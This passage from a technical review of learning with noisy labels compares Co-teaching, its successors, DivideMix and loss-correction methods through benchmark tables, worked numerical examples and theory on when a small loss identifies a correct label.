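| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.55 | **61.87** | 44.52 | 52.13 | 54.23 |

Self-paced MentorNet selects examples by loss with one network, so comparing it with Co-teaching gives a rough estimate of what the second network adds. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, the single network gains 22 points over standard training, and Co-teaching gains only 3 more. With 45% pair noise, the single network gains 9 points and Co-teaching another 14. Exchanging examples between networks therefore seems to help most under pair noise. A plausible reason is that pair noise consistently flips labels to a neighbouring class, so a single network can easily become confident in that class and keep selecting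 examples that confirm it.

Han and colleagues also measured label precision, the share of selected examples with correct labels. Decoupling's label precision was no higher than standard training's, as expected from its selection rule. On MNIST with symmetric noise, Co-teaching and MentorNet had about the same label precision, but Co-teaching was still slightly more accurate, which Han and colleagues attribute to the different abilities of its two networks. With pair noise, Co-teaching had higher label precision than MentorNet as well as higher accuracy.

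At 20% symmetric noise, forward correction beats Co-teaching on all three datasets, by almost 8 points on CIFAR-100. One likely reason is that forward correction trains on every image, whereas Co-teaching leaves out about 26 of every 128, including some that are difficult but correctly labelled. This is a considerable loss on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. At 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, forward correction still scores within half a point of Co-teaching, but it fails completely under 45% pair noise, where its estimate of the noise transition matrix is inaccurate. Co-teaching's advantage is therefore largest where errors are frequent and concentrated on one wrong class.

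### How much depends on τ?

In all these experiments, Han and colleagues assumed that the noise rate was known and set τ equal to it. They then ran Co-teaching on MNIST with values of τ from 0.5 to 1.5 times the true noise rate. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| τ as a multiple of the true noise rate | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 45% | 66.74 | 77.86 | 87.63 | **97.89** | 69.47 |
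| Symmetric 50% | 75.89 | 82.00 | 91.32 | **98.62** | 79.43 |
| Symmetric 20% | 94.94 | 96.25 | 97.25 | 98.90 | **99.39** |

Setting the drop rate to the true noise rate does not give the best accuracy in any row. With 45% pair noise, dropping 56% of examples gives accuracy 10 points higher than dropping 45%, but dropping 68% gives accuracy 18 points lower. A developer who overestimates the noise rate can therefore get an excellent network or a poor one, depending on the size of the error.

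Chance explains a little of the gain from dropping a larger share of examples than the noise rate. A batch of 128 with 45% noise has about 70 correct labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.6. If a batch has only 65 correct labels and the program keeps 70 examples, at least five of those kept have wrong labels, however good the ranking. Averaged over all batches, this adds about two wrong labels per batch. The rest of the gain probably comes from avoiding errors in the ranking, which is least reliable near the cut-off. When the drop rate is 1.25 times the noise rate, each network keeps only 56 examples and so avoids most of the doubtful ones. Discarding correct labels does little harm on MNIST, where the images of a digit resemble one another. It could do more harm on CIFAR-100, but Han and colleagues ran this test only on MNIST.

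They attribute the collapse at 1.5 times the noise rate to a lack of training data, but this is not entirely convincing, since each network still trains on about a third of every batch under pair noise. The scores of 69.47% and 79.43% lie just below 70% and 80% and vary by only 0.02 points between runs. One conjecture from these averages is that the networks learned seven or eight of the ten digits almost perfectly and the rest not at all. The filter ranks the whole batch without regard to class, so if the harder digits have larger losses, a strict filter could remove them entirely.

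The schedule matters less than τ. On MNIST, Han and colleagues varied T_k between 5 and 15 and also tried curved schedules, in which the drop rate depends on √T or T². Under pair noise, eight of the nine combinations scored between 87.3% and 88.4%. The ninth, with √T and T_k = 5, scored 75.6%, although both faster and slower schedules did well.

Later users have run into the same two difficulties, that τ must be chosen and that Co-teaching ignores classes when it selects examples. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses Co-teaching to separate real changes in the night sky from false detections. It lists the need to specify a drop rate as a practical limitation, and notes that ranking the whole batch together can discard informative examples of real events when the wrong labels are mostly in the other class.

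Han and colleagues suggest estimating an unknown noise rate from validation data. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) finds the fixed schedule suboptimal when the noise rate is unknown, and instead sets the drop rate for each batch according to how many examples the two networks classify differently, with a cap of 50%. This removes the need to know τ in advance but introduces other constants.

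### Should the two networks disagree or agree?

The first successor, Co-teaching+, addresses the two networks' tendency to become alike. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, trained pairs of small networks on MNIST and measured how much their output probabilities differed. The difference shrank steadily under Co-teaching but persisted under Decoupling. Once the two networks make the same mistakes, they can no longer correct each other, and Co-teaching works like self-paced MentorNet.

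Co-teaching+ therefore combines the two rules. From each batch, it first keeps only the examples for which the networks predict different classes. Each network then picks its small-loss examples from this subset, and the two exchange them as before. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues began with 20 epochs of plain Co-teaching.

Yu and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than Co-teaching on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in both hard settings. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, their method reached 41.19% accuracy under 50% symmetric noise, compared with 37.09% for Co-teaching. Under 45% pair noise it reached only 26.54%, which was below Co-teaching's 27.41% and hardly better than the 26.14% of standard training.

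Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, came to the opposite conclusion about disagreement. On CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer network and 50% symmetric noise, their runs of Co-teaching scored 71.30% and those of Co-teaching+ only 57.05%. They argue that Co-teaching+ trains on too few examples. For instance, if the networks disagree on 26 of 128 examples and drop half of those, only 13 are left for the update. The networks also tend to disagree on difficult examples, where a small loss may be a less reliable sign of a correct label.

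Their own method, JoCoR, makes the networks agree more. It gives each example a single joint loss:

$$\ell(x) = (1-\lambda)\big[\ell_{\text{CE}}(p_1, \tilde y) + \ell_{\text{CE}}(p_2, \tilde y)\big] + \lambda\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_1 \Vert p_2) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_2 \Vert p_1)\big]$$

The first bracket adds up the cross-entropy losses of the two networks, whose predictions are p₁ and p₂. The second measures how far apart the predictions are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The program keeps the examples with the smallest joint loss and updates both networks on them, so the networks don't exchange examples. The reasoning is that networks with different starting points will often agree on a correct class but seldom on the same wrong one. An example therefore passes the filter only if both networks fit its label and agree with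 each other.

With 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, JoCoR reached 79.41%, 8 points more than Co-teaching on the same network. With 80% symmetric noise, the gap shrank to about a point (27.78% against 26.58%), less than the spread between runs. Wei and colleagues also tested JoCoR at 50% noise without its agreement term. This version was about as accurate as Co-teaching and selected slightly cleaner examples, but its accuracy still declined after an early peak, as Co-teaching's did. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, JoCoR with the agreement term did much better than either, and on MNIST the decline almost disappeared. In these tests, the exchange of examples could be replaced, and the pressure to agree did more to prevent memorisation.

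This evidence comes mainly from symmetric noise, where wrong labels are scattered and two networks are unlikely to agree on the same one. Under 45% pair noise, which Wei and colleagues didn't test, the networks could well agree on the neighbouring class. Their "asymmetric 40%" noise affects only half of the classes, so only 20% of all labels are wrong, and JoCoR beat Co-teaching there by less than 3 points on CIFAR-10. JoCoR also requires tuning λ in addition to the drop rate. Wei and colleagues chose λ using a clean validation set or, if the validation labels were noisy, a small-loss selection from it.

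### Keeping the images and dropping the labels

Co-teaching, Co-teaching+ and JoCoR all ignore a rejected image for the rest of the step, although usually only its label is wrong. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) shows this drawback in one class of medical images, when image-dependent noise affected 20% of the labels. Co-teaching selected almost all of the class's correctly labelled images, but its accuracy on the class was only about the same as standard training's. Many wrongly labelled images also had low losses and passed the filter, including a substantial share of the images that belonged to this class but carried another label. DISC, which also corrects the labels of rejected images, had the highest accuracy on the class.

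Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, turned the rejected images into training data without labels. Their method borrows from semi-supervised learning, which combines a labelled set with a larger or smaller unlabelled one. It again uses two networks and proceeds as follows on CIFAR-10:

1. Both networks train on all the data for ten epochs.
2. For each network, the program fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses of all the training examples. From these it calculates the probability w that an example belongs to the curve with the smaller average loss, and treats w as the probability that the label is correct.
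3. Examples with w of at least 0.5 form the labelled set, and the others lose their labels. Each network trains on the division made with the other network's losses.
4. In the labelled set, the program replaces each label y by a mixture of the label and the network's prediction p, namely wy + (1 − w)p. For an image without a label, it averages the predictions of both networks over several altered copies of the image.
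5. It makes these targets more decisive, blends pairs of images together with their targets, and trains the network on the blends.

Suppose a picture carries the label "dog" with w = 0.6, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. The new target is 0.64 for "dog" and 0.36 for "cat", so a doubtful label still counts, but less. If w were 0.3, the program would discard the label and use the networks' shared prediction, probably "cat", as the target.

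DivideMix estimates the division between clean and mislabelled examples from the losses, so users don't have to supply the noise rate. It still needs some tuning. Li and colleagues used a small validation set to choose the weight of the unlabelled images, and the value differed between noise levels. They also had to adapt the method for asymmetric noise. The networks learned these errors with confidence during the first ten epochs, so nearly all the losses were close to zero and the two curves could not separate the clean examples from the mislabelled ones. Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty on confident predictions during those epochs.

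With 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, DivideMix averaged 94.4% accuracy over the last ten epochs, compared with 57.9% for standard training. Here, 50% is the share of labels redrawn at random, and only about 45% were wrong because some redrawn labels were still correct. Under Co-teaching's stricter convention, which counts only wrong labels as noise, DivideMix reached 94.9% at 40% noise and 94.3% at 60%, so about 94.6% is a reasonable guess for 50%.

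Very little of DivideMix's advantage over Co-teaching came from the exchange between the networks. At 50% noise, one network from the pair scored 93.7% on its own, compared with 93.3% for a single network trained on its own division of the data. Averaging the two networks' predictions at test time added another 0.7 points. The exchange helped more in harder cases, such as CIFAR-100 with 90% noise, where it raised accuracy from 27.2% to 29.2%. Most of the advantage must come from the images DivideMix retains, the blending, and the stronger network, which has 18 layers and trained for 300 epochs.

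### Scores in recent comparisons

Recent papers often test symmetric noise at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% rather than the 50% used here. *NCSAM Noise-Compensated Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Noisy Label Learning* (2026) reports scores for earlier methods on 18-layer networks, including Co-teaching and two stronger competitors, CTRR and RegCE. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) introduces ANTIDOTE, a loss function that tolerates wrong labels and needs no second network. The table compares these scores with the older ones, all in per cent on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise.

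| Method and network | 40% noise | 50% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching, nine layers (2018) | | 74.0 | |
| Co-teaching, seven layers (rerun of 2020) | | 71.3 | |
| JoCoR, seven layers (2020) | | 79.4 | |
| Co-teaching, 18 layers (listed in 2026) | 87.7 | | 85.1 |
| ANTIDOTE (2025) | | | 83.2 |
| CTRR, 18 layers (listed in 2026) | 92.2 | | 87.3 |
| RegCE, 18 layers (listed in 2026) | 92.2 | | 87.5 |
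| DivideMix, 18 layers (2020) | 94.9 | | 94.3 |

A larger network and a newer training recipe seem to raise Co-teaching's score by more than 10 points, more than JoCoR gained by changing the algorithm. Scores from papers that use different networks are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods. DivideMix still leads by a wide margin at 60% noise, and Li and Zhu (2024) also judge semi-supervised methods superior in their survey, *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*. The order may differ at 80% noise, where the 2026 comparison reports 83.7% for CTRR, above DivideMix's 79.8% under the stricter convention, and only 44.2% for Co-teaching.

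Recent work that still selects samples by loss mostly combines this with other techniques. *ε-Softmax* (2025), for example, proposes a new loss function and combines it with sample selection, predicted labels and blended images to compete with methods like DivideMix.

These comparisons are less informative about 45% pair noise. The usual asymmetric recipe for CIFAR-10, which the ANTIDOTE experiments also follow, relabels trucks as cars, birds as aeroplanes and deer as horses, and swaps the labels of cats and dogs. It leaves the other five classes intact, so again only half of the stated share of labels is wrong. DivideMix scored 92.1% in a similar setting with 40% asymmetric noise, but that problem is much easier than the 45% pair noise under which Co-teaching scored 72.6%.

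## When does a small loss identify a correct label?

Co-teaching and DivideMix both assume that wrong labels tend to have larger losses than correct ones. Han and colleagues supported this assumption with experiments but left the theory to future work. When they introduced Masking, which models the labelling errors instead of filtering examples, they also pointed out that selecting examples during training produces a biased sample. If a filter drops most of the blurred cat photos, for instance, the network learns mainly from sharp ones. This bias makes it hard to prove statistical consistency, which means that, as data grow without limit, training on noisy labels leads to the same classifier as training on clean labels.

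### The losses of an ideal network

In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) work out when a ranking by loss is correct. They assume that every image has exactly one correct class and that labelling errors depend only on that class, so a transition matrix T describes these errors completely. They begin with an ideal network that minimises the average cross-entropy over unlimited noisy data.

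Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities match the actual frequencies of the labels. Since the errors don't depend on the image, nothing in a picture of a cat reveals whether its label is wrong. The ideal network therefore gives all cats the same probabilities, which are the entries in the cat row of the matrix:

$$\hat p_k(x) = T_{y(x),\,k}$$

Here y(x) is the correct class of image x, and k is any class. The network predicts the correct class for every image if and only if each diagonal entry of T is the largest in its row.

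Ranking examples correctly by loss also requires each diagonal entry of T to be the largest in its column. For example, suppose two pictures are labelled "cat", one of a cat and one of a bird. Their losses are −log T(cat, cat) and −log T(bird, cat), so the correct label has the smaller loss only if T(cat, cat) is the larger entry.

A matrix can meet the row condition and fail the column condition. Suppose annotators label 40% of cats correctly and spread the rest evenly over the other nine classes, but call 45% of birds "cat" and the rest "bird". The ideal network classifies both animals correctly. But a cat labelled "cat" has a loss of 0.92 and a bird labelled "cat" has a loss of 0.80, so the filter would select the mislabelled birds before the correctly labelled cats.

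The two worked examples meet both conditions, but by very different margins:

| Ideal network | Pair noise, 45% | Symmetric noise, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a correctly labelled image | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Loss of a mislabelled image | 0.80 | 2.89 |
| Error in the probabilities must stay below | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The last row comes from a second theorem, which covers networks that are only close to ideal. If none of the network's probabilities differs from the ideal one by more than ε, an image with the correct label ỹ still has a smaller loss than an image of class j with the same label, provided that

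$$\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(T_{\tilde y \tilde y} - T_{j \tilde y}\big)$$

Real networks violate this condition at the start and end of training. Under 45% pair noise, an untrained network gives every class a probability of 0.1, whereas the ideal value for the correct class is 0.55. A network that has memorised its training set gives a bird labelled "cat" a probability near 1 for "cat", whereas the ideal value is 0.45. The theorem can apply only between these stages, and a tolerance of 0.05 for every image is strict. Gui and colleagues accept that in practice the condition usually holds for only some examples, which is enough to select a small clean set.

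Their experiments on CIFAR-10 follow the theory's predictions. With symmetric noise, the losses of correct and wrong labels stayed fairly well separated at noise settings from 30% to 60%. With pair noise, they separated less clearly at 30% and 40%. At 50% and 60%, where the column condition fails, many wrong labels had smaller losses than correct ones. Networks trained on more of the noisy data should be closer to ideal, and they also selected cleaner examples.

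### From a correct ranking to a good sample

The theorems compare only images with the same recorded label, whereas Co-teaching ranks all the images in a batch together. With an ideal network, this causes no problems in the worked examples because every class has the same two losses. It can cause problems when some classes have more label errors than others, so Gui and colleagues rank the examples within each recorded class separately. They also average each example's loss over all epochs because it fluctuates from one epoch to the next.

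Ranking by class made almost no difference under 40% pair noise on CIFAR-10, where it raised the share of correct labels among the selected examples from 84.6% to 84.7%. As the theory predicts, it helped more under the asymmetric recipe that corrupts only half of the classes, raising the share from 92.0% to 95.0%.

Selection was much less effective with 100 classes. Under 40% pair noise, about 60% of randomly picked examples have correct labels. Co-teaching's selection raised this to 81.4% on CIFAR-10 but only to 65.2% on CIFAR-100, where the new ranking reached 69.7%. Each CIFAR-100 class has a tenth as many images as a CIFAR-10 class, so a network probably stays further from the ideal.

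The full method trains on all the noisy data first, selects examples once, and then trains again on those examples. In this setting it keeps 52% of the examples, less than the 60% implied by the noise rate. On CIFAR-10 with 40% pair noise, its final accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 71.8% for Co-teaching and 83.4% for JoCoR on the same type of network. On CIFAR-100 it scored 53.3%, slightly below JoCoR's 53.7%.

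The objection about bias still applies despite these results. In the idealised setting, all correctly labelled images of cats have the same loss, so a filter doesn't favour sharp images over blurred ones. Real losses differ within a class, and no theorem here covers a network trained on the examples that the filter selects.

Selection can also change the balance between classes, even when every class starts with the same number of images. The asymmetric recipe swaps 40% of the labels of cats and dogs but leaves frogs untouched. A filter that follows each class's noise rate then keeps every frog but only 52% as many images labelled "cat". In a version of the method that also used the rejected images without their labels, final accuracy was 85.7% with this imbalance, compared with 90.3% when Gui and colleagues trimmed every class to the same size. A compromise between the two scored 90.6%.

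### Hard images and rare classes

A correctly labelled image can have a larger loss than a mislabelled one if it is hard to classify even with perfect labels. In CIFAR-10's order of classes, pair noise turns 45% of birds into "cat" and 45% of cats into "deer". Suppose a correctly labelled photo of a cat is so blurred that even the best classifier would give "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "frog" 0.3. Since frogs never get the label "cat" here, an ideal network trained on the noisy labels gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385, and the loss is 0.95. A sharp picture of a bird labelled "cat" has a loss of 0.80, so the filter drops the blurred cat before the bird.

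The same thing happens to any cat that is less than 82% recognisable in this sense, because 0.82 × 0.55 is about 0.45. Under 50% symmetric noise, the blurred cat's loss is 1.00, far below the 2.89 of a mislabelled bird, so its loss doesn't make it look mislabelled. Hard images and wrong labels are therefore easiest to confuse under the same type of noise that leaves the narrowest margin for the network's own errors.

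Rare classes pose a different problem, because early in training a network may have learned little more than how common each label is. Suppose a training set contains 5,000 cats and 50 lynxes, and labellers call 1% of the cats "lynx". Half of the 100 "lynx" labels are then wrong. An ideal network's losses separate the correct "lynx" labels from the wrong ones perfectly, since it gives "lynx" a probability of 1 for real lynxes and 0.01 for cats. A network that has learned only how common each label is gives "lynx" a probability of about 0.02 for every image, so all 100 images labelled "lynx" have a loss of 3.9 and the others have losses close to zero.

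A filter that drops 1% of the data, the true noise rate, removes 50 of these 100 images more or less at random, including about 25 of the 50 real lynxes. That leaves the network even fewer examples of the class. Ranking images separately within each labeled class solves this only if the filter is also given the 50% noise rate of the "lynx" label. Gui and colleagues compared selection with and without ranking by class, and their results support it, but they used only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have no rare classes because all their classes are equal in size.

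### Errors that follow the image

Gui and colleagues left instance-dependent noise to future work, and their argument doesn't extend to it. Suppose 5% of cats are small, dark and easy to mistake for dogs, and labellers call 70% of them "dog". Only 3.5% of all cats have a wrong label, so the average transition matrix looks harmless. But for the dark cats, the ideal network learns a probability of 0.7 for "dog", so the wrong label has a loss of 0.36 and the correct one a loss of 1.20. More data would only reinforce this wrong ranking.

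This problem also seems to occur with errors made by real labellers. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) examined CIFAR-100N, where about 40% of the labels are wrong. Among the examples whose small losses made their labels look cleanest, the training target proposed by the networks matched the recorded label 99.7% of the time but was correct only 74.7% of the time. About a quarter of the recorded labels in this group were therefore wrong.

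### Two networks with the same errors

Yu and colleagues found that the two networks in Co-teaching grow more alike during training. They therefore catch fewer of each other's mistakes. Suppose each network wrongly passes 20 of every 100 mislabelled images. Only about four images would pass both networks if their mistakes were independent, but all 20 would if the networks had become identical.

The theory of the ideal network gives one reason for this convergence. Each transition matrix has only one ideal set of probabilities, so two networks that both approach it must become alike. Under class-dependent noise the convergence is harmless, because the ideal network ranks the labels correctly. For the dark cats, however, both networks give the wrong label a higher probability than the correct one, so their agreement is no evidence that the label is right.

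### Which scores find wrong labels best?

The loss is only one possible score. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many alternatives on image collections and tables of measurements, with 17 combinations of dataset and noise in all. They divided each detector into three parts:

- **Source of the predictions.** They come either from a network trained on the example itself or, through cross-validation, from one that has never seen it.
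- **Measure of disagreement.** It compares a prediction with the recorded label. Cross-entropy is one such measure.
- **Use of the training history.** A detector can use the last epoch alone or combine all epochs.

Every detector had to flag a share of examples equal to the true noise rate, and the benchmark measured the share of wrong labels each detector missed. Because the number of flags equaled the number of wrong labels, each missed error also meant one correct label flagged by mistake. A detector that flags examples at random would miss 80% of the errors at 20% noise and 50% at 50% noise.

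Co-teaching's rule corresponds to cross-entropy in the last epoch. The most consistent detector averages the network's probabilities over all epochs, then computes a margin by subtracting the recorded label's log probability from the highest log probability among the other classes. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels that each detector missed.

| Dataset and noise | Loss in the last epoch | Average loss | Margin of average probabilities |
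|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 8.5 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, pair 20% | 13.3 | 15.6 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 9.6 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-100, pair 20% | 49.3 | 47.1 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, 9% | 33.9 | 26.3 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% | 15.8 | 17.2 | 12.6 |
| Clothing1M, 38% | 32.3 | 32.1 | 28.4 |
| Food-101N (photographs of dishes), 19% | 43.8 | 36.2 | 35.1 |

The margin helps most under pair noise. An ideal network gives the blurred cat a probability of 0.385 for "cat" and 0.315 for "deer", its next most likely label, so the margin is −0.20 and the label looks correct. The sharp bird labelled "cat" has 0.45 for "cat" and 0.55 for "bird", which gives a margin of +0.20. The loss ranks these two images in the wrong order because it depends only on the probability of the recorded label, while the margin ranks them correctly because it also uses the probability of the most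 likely other label.

Averaging probabilities also limits the influence of a single bad epoch. If a network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.8 in one epoch and 0.001 in another, the average probability is still 0.4, but the average loss is 3.6, about the same as if the probability had been 0.03 in both epochs.

Using cross-validation to guard against memorisation didn't consistently improve detection. On CIFAR-10 with pair noise, the last epoch's margin missed 11.7% of the wrong labels without cross-validation and 29.1% with it. No detector was best in every case. On a small medical dataset of fetal heart measurements, the margin of average probabilities missed 30.6% of the wrong labels, while CTRL, which groups examples by their training histories, missed 20.9% in its best version.

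Human errors remained harder to detect. With the same images and network architecture, the best detector missed 5.6% of the errors under 50% symmetric noise but 12.6% of those in the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, even though that version has fewer wrong labels. On Clothing1M and Food-101N, every detector missed more than a quarter of the errors.

The benchmark has two gaps that matter for the worked examples. Its pair noise stops at 20%, well below the 45% at which the margin between correct and wrong labels almost disappears. It also scores networks trained on all the noisy labels, so it tests Co-teaching's ranking rule without the filtering and exchange that would change what the networks learn.

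### Weights learned from clean examples

A small set of examples with checked labels provides evidence that doesn't come from the noisy data. Meta-learned reweighting uses this set to give each training example a weight between 0 and 1. The program takes a trial training step and calculates how each weight affects the loss on the checked examples. It raises the weights of examples that would lower this loss, reduces the weights of those that would increase it, and then takes the real training step with the new weights.

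Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed this procedure for two classes with labels +1 and −1 and a squared-error loss. To a close approximation, the weight of example i changes at each step by

$$\Delta w_i \approx \beta \, u_i \sum_{j} K(x_i, x_j)\, u_j$$

where the sum runs over the clean examples, u is the network's output minus the label, and β is a step size. The kernel K measures how strongly a training step on one image changes the output for another. It is positive if the two outputs move together and negative if they move apart.

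At the start, all outputs are zero, so u is the label with its sign reversed. Suppose cats have the label +1 and dogs −1. A cat is similar to the clean cats and dissimilar to the clean dogs, so the sum has the sign that corresponds to cats. The product is then positive and the weight rises if the recorded label is also "cat", whereas the product is negative and the weight falls if the label is "dog".

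The theorem describes three phases:

1. **Alignment.** The weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled ones fall to 0.
2. **Filtering.** The weights stay there while the network learns from the correct labels, until its error on the clean examples is close to zero.
3. **Loss of the signal.** Once the network fits the clean examples, their u is almost zero and so is the sum. Small approximation errors then determine the weights, and wrong labels may regain influence.

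Weights of exactly zero matter because, according to earlier work that Zhang and colleagues discuss, a very large network can do no better than with ordinary training if every example keeps a positive weight. In their own experiment with two classes of MNIST digits, the weights of mislabelled images rose slightly above zero late in training. The weights are therefore most reliable before the network has completely fitted the clean examples.

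The theorem places no explicit limit on the noise rate, but its other assumptions are strong. The network must be extremely wide, and the untrained network's kernel must be positive for any two images of the same class and negative for any two of different classes. If the kernel met this condition, a simple vote among the clean examples would classify every training image correctly. Zhang and colleagues also give weaker versions of the condition, which allow a constant shift in the kernel. They check these on the two-class MNIST task, which is much easier than classifying photographs into 100 classes.

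Their practical method replaces the kernel with the similarity between features from the network's second-to-last layer, which takes less computation. With 2,000 clean examples, it scored 87.0% on CIFAR-10 under 50% symmetric noise, compared with 83.3% for Co-teaching and 87.3% for FINE, another selection method. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels shifted between related classes, it scored 73.2%, compared with 47.7% for Co-teaching and 61.7% for FINE. The clean examples may explain much of this gain, since Co-teaching doesn't use any.

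### When the correction is wrong too

Methods such as DivideMix replace doubtful labels with the network's own predictions, which may be no more accurate. DivideMix uses a single score to weight the recorded label and the prediction, so the prediction gets more weight when the label seems less reliable. Fan and Li object that an unreliable label doesn't make the prediction reliable, especially if the network has learned from similar errors.

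Their method, TRACE, gives each source its own score. The score s for the recorded label combines its loss, the agreement between two networks, and how much the image's similarity to other images changes from layer to layer. The score r for the prediction is, in the standard setting, its highest class probability. The weights of the two sources are

$$a = s, \qquad b = (1 - s)\,r$$

If s = 0.3 and the prediction is confident (r = 0.9), the prediction gets a weight of 0.63 and contributes more to the new target than the label does. If r = 0.4, its weight is 0.28, slightly less than the label's 0.3. The sum of the two weights determines how much the image counts in training, so an image with neither a reliable label nor a confident prediction has less influence.

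Fan and Li added TRACE to RoLR, another method that corrects labels, and tested it on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise. For mislabelled images with low scores, the share of correct predictions rose from 72.9% to 84.7%. Final test accuracy rose much less, from 74.7% to 76.2%. Most of that gain came from judging the recorded label better, and scoring the prediction separately added only about 0.2 points.

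With the human labeling errors in CIFAR-100N, the share of correct predictions for such images rose only from 59.7% to 60.4%. High confidence does little to rule out wrong predictions there, because a network that has learned a consistent human mistake can repeat it confidently.

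## How can a model of the labelling errors correct the training?

Loss correction keeps every training example and its recorded label, and uses the transition matrix T to account for labelling errors in the loss. With the right matrix and enough data, training on noisy labels leads to the same classifier as training on clean ones.

The method starts from an identity. Suppose that labelling errors depend only on the correct class. A picture x carries the label j if it belongs to some class i and the labeller turns i into j, so adding up over all classes gives

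$$P(\tilde y = j \mid x) = \sum_i T_{ij}\, P(y = i \mid x), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde p(x) = T^{\top} p(x)$$

Here p(x) is the list of clean class probabilities and p̃(x) is the list of noisy ones. A network trained on noisy labels learns p̃, but the developer wants p.

In a two-class problem where labellers call 20% of cats "dog" and 40% of dogs "cat", the rows of T are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). A blurred picture that shows a cat with probability 0.4 gets the label "cat" with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.56. An uncorrected network learns this value and predicts "cat", although "dog" is more likely. It makes the same mistake for every picture whose clean probability of "cat" lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Solving the identity for the clean probability gives the correct value, (0.56 − 0.4)/0.4 = 0.4.

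### Backward correction

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, used this idea to correct the loss in two-class problems. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended it to many classes and deep networks under the name backward correction. For each picture, the program computes the loss for every possible label and multiplies this list by the inverse of T:

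$$\ell^{\leftarrow} = T^{-1}\,\ell$$

In the example, the rows of the inverse are (1.5, −0.5) and (−1, 2). The corrected loss for a picture labelled "cat" is therefore 1.5 times its "cat" loss minus half its "dog" loss. The table shows the effect when the picture certainly shows a cat and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. The last column is for forward correction, described below.

| Recorded label | Probability of this label | Ordinary loss | Backward-corrected loss | Forward-corrected loss |
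|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.8 | 0.11 | −0.99 | 0.27 |
| "dog" | 0.2 | 2.30 | 4.50 | 1.43 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

The average backward-corrected loss is 0.11, the same as the loss for the picture with its correct label. The two are equal for any network and any picture, because averaging over the noisy labels multiplies the losses by T, which cancels the inverse of T used in the correction. The corrected loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the clean loss.

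The individual values are much more extreme than the average, and some are negative, with no lower limit. As the network becomes certain that a picture labelled "cat" shows a cat, its "dog" loss grows without bound, and half of that loss counts as a reward. The reverse happens for pictures labelled "dog", so a network that can memorise individual pictures can push its average loss towards minus infinity.

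### Forward correction

Forward correction, also from Patrini and colleagues, leaves the loss alone and changes the predictions. The network outputs its clean probabilities p, the program multiplies them by the transpose of T, and cross-entropy compares the result with the recorded label:

$$\ell^{\rightarrow}(x, \tilde y) = -\log \sum_i T_{i\tilde y}\; p_i(x)$$

For the cat picture, forward correction changes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.76 and 0.24. The average loss is then 0.50 and the clean loss is 0.11, so forward correction doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the clean loss. But both losses are lowest at the same prediction. For a picture that certainly shows a cat, ordinary cross-entropy on the noisy labels is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, whereas the forward-corrected loss keeps falling until that probability reaches 1.

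Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections with a known matrix and with one estimated from the noisy data. On CIFAR-10, they mislabelled 60% of the images in five of the ten classes. On CIFAR-100, they relabelled 60% of the images in each class as the next class in its group of five related classes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, each from a single run.

| | CIFAR-10, 32 layers | CIFAR-100, 44 layers |
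|---|---|---|
| No added noise, standard training | 90.1 | 68.5 |
| Standard training | 53.6 | 17.1 |
| Backward, known T | 74.3 | 36.8 |
| Backward, estimated T | 66.7 | 18.5 |
| Forward, known T | 87.6 | 68.4 |
| Forward, estimated T | 77.6 | 15.9 |

Forward correction with the true matrix T almost completely cancelled the effect of the noise on CIFAR-100, even though wrong labels outnumbered correct ones in every class. Knowing T is an extra assumption that makes this possible. The whole gain disappeared when the matrix was estimated instead.

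Backward correction did worse than forward correction even with the true matrix T. Both methods are optimal with unlimited data, so Patrini and colleagues suspect either numerical problems from inverting T or a change in the shape of the loss that makes it harder to minimise. They suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which amounts to assuming less noise than there is.

### Why 45% noise can be harder to undo than 50%

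The singular values of T measure how much the matrix stretches or shrinks differences between lists of probabilities, and they determine how much inverting T can magnify errors. The smallest singular value corresponds to the strongest shrinkage. Inverting T reverses that shrinkage, so it can magnify errors by up to the reciprocal of that value.

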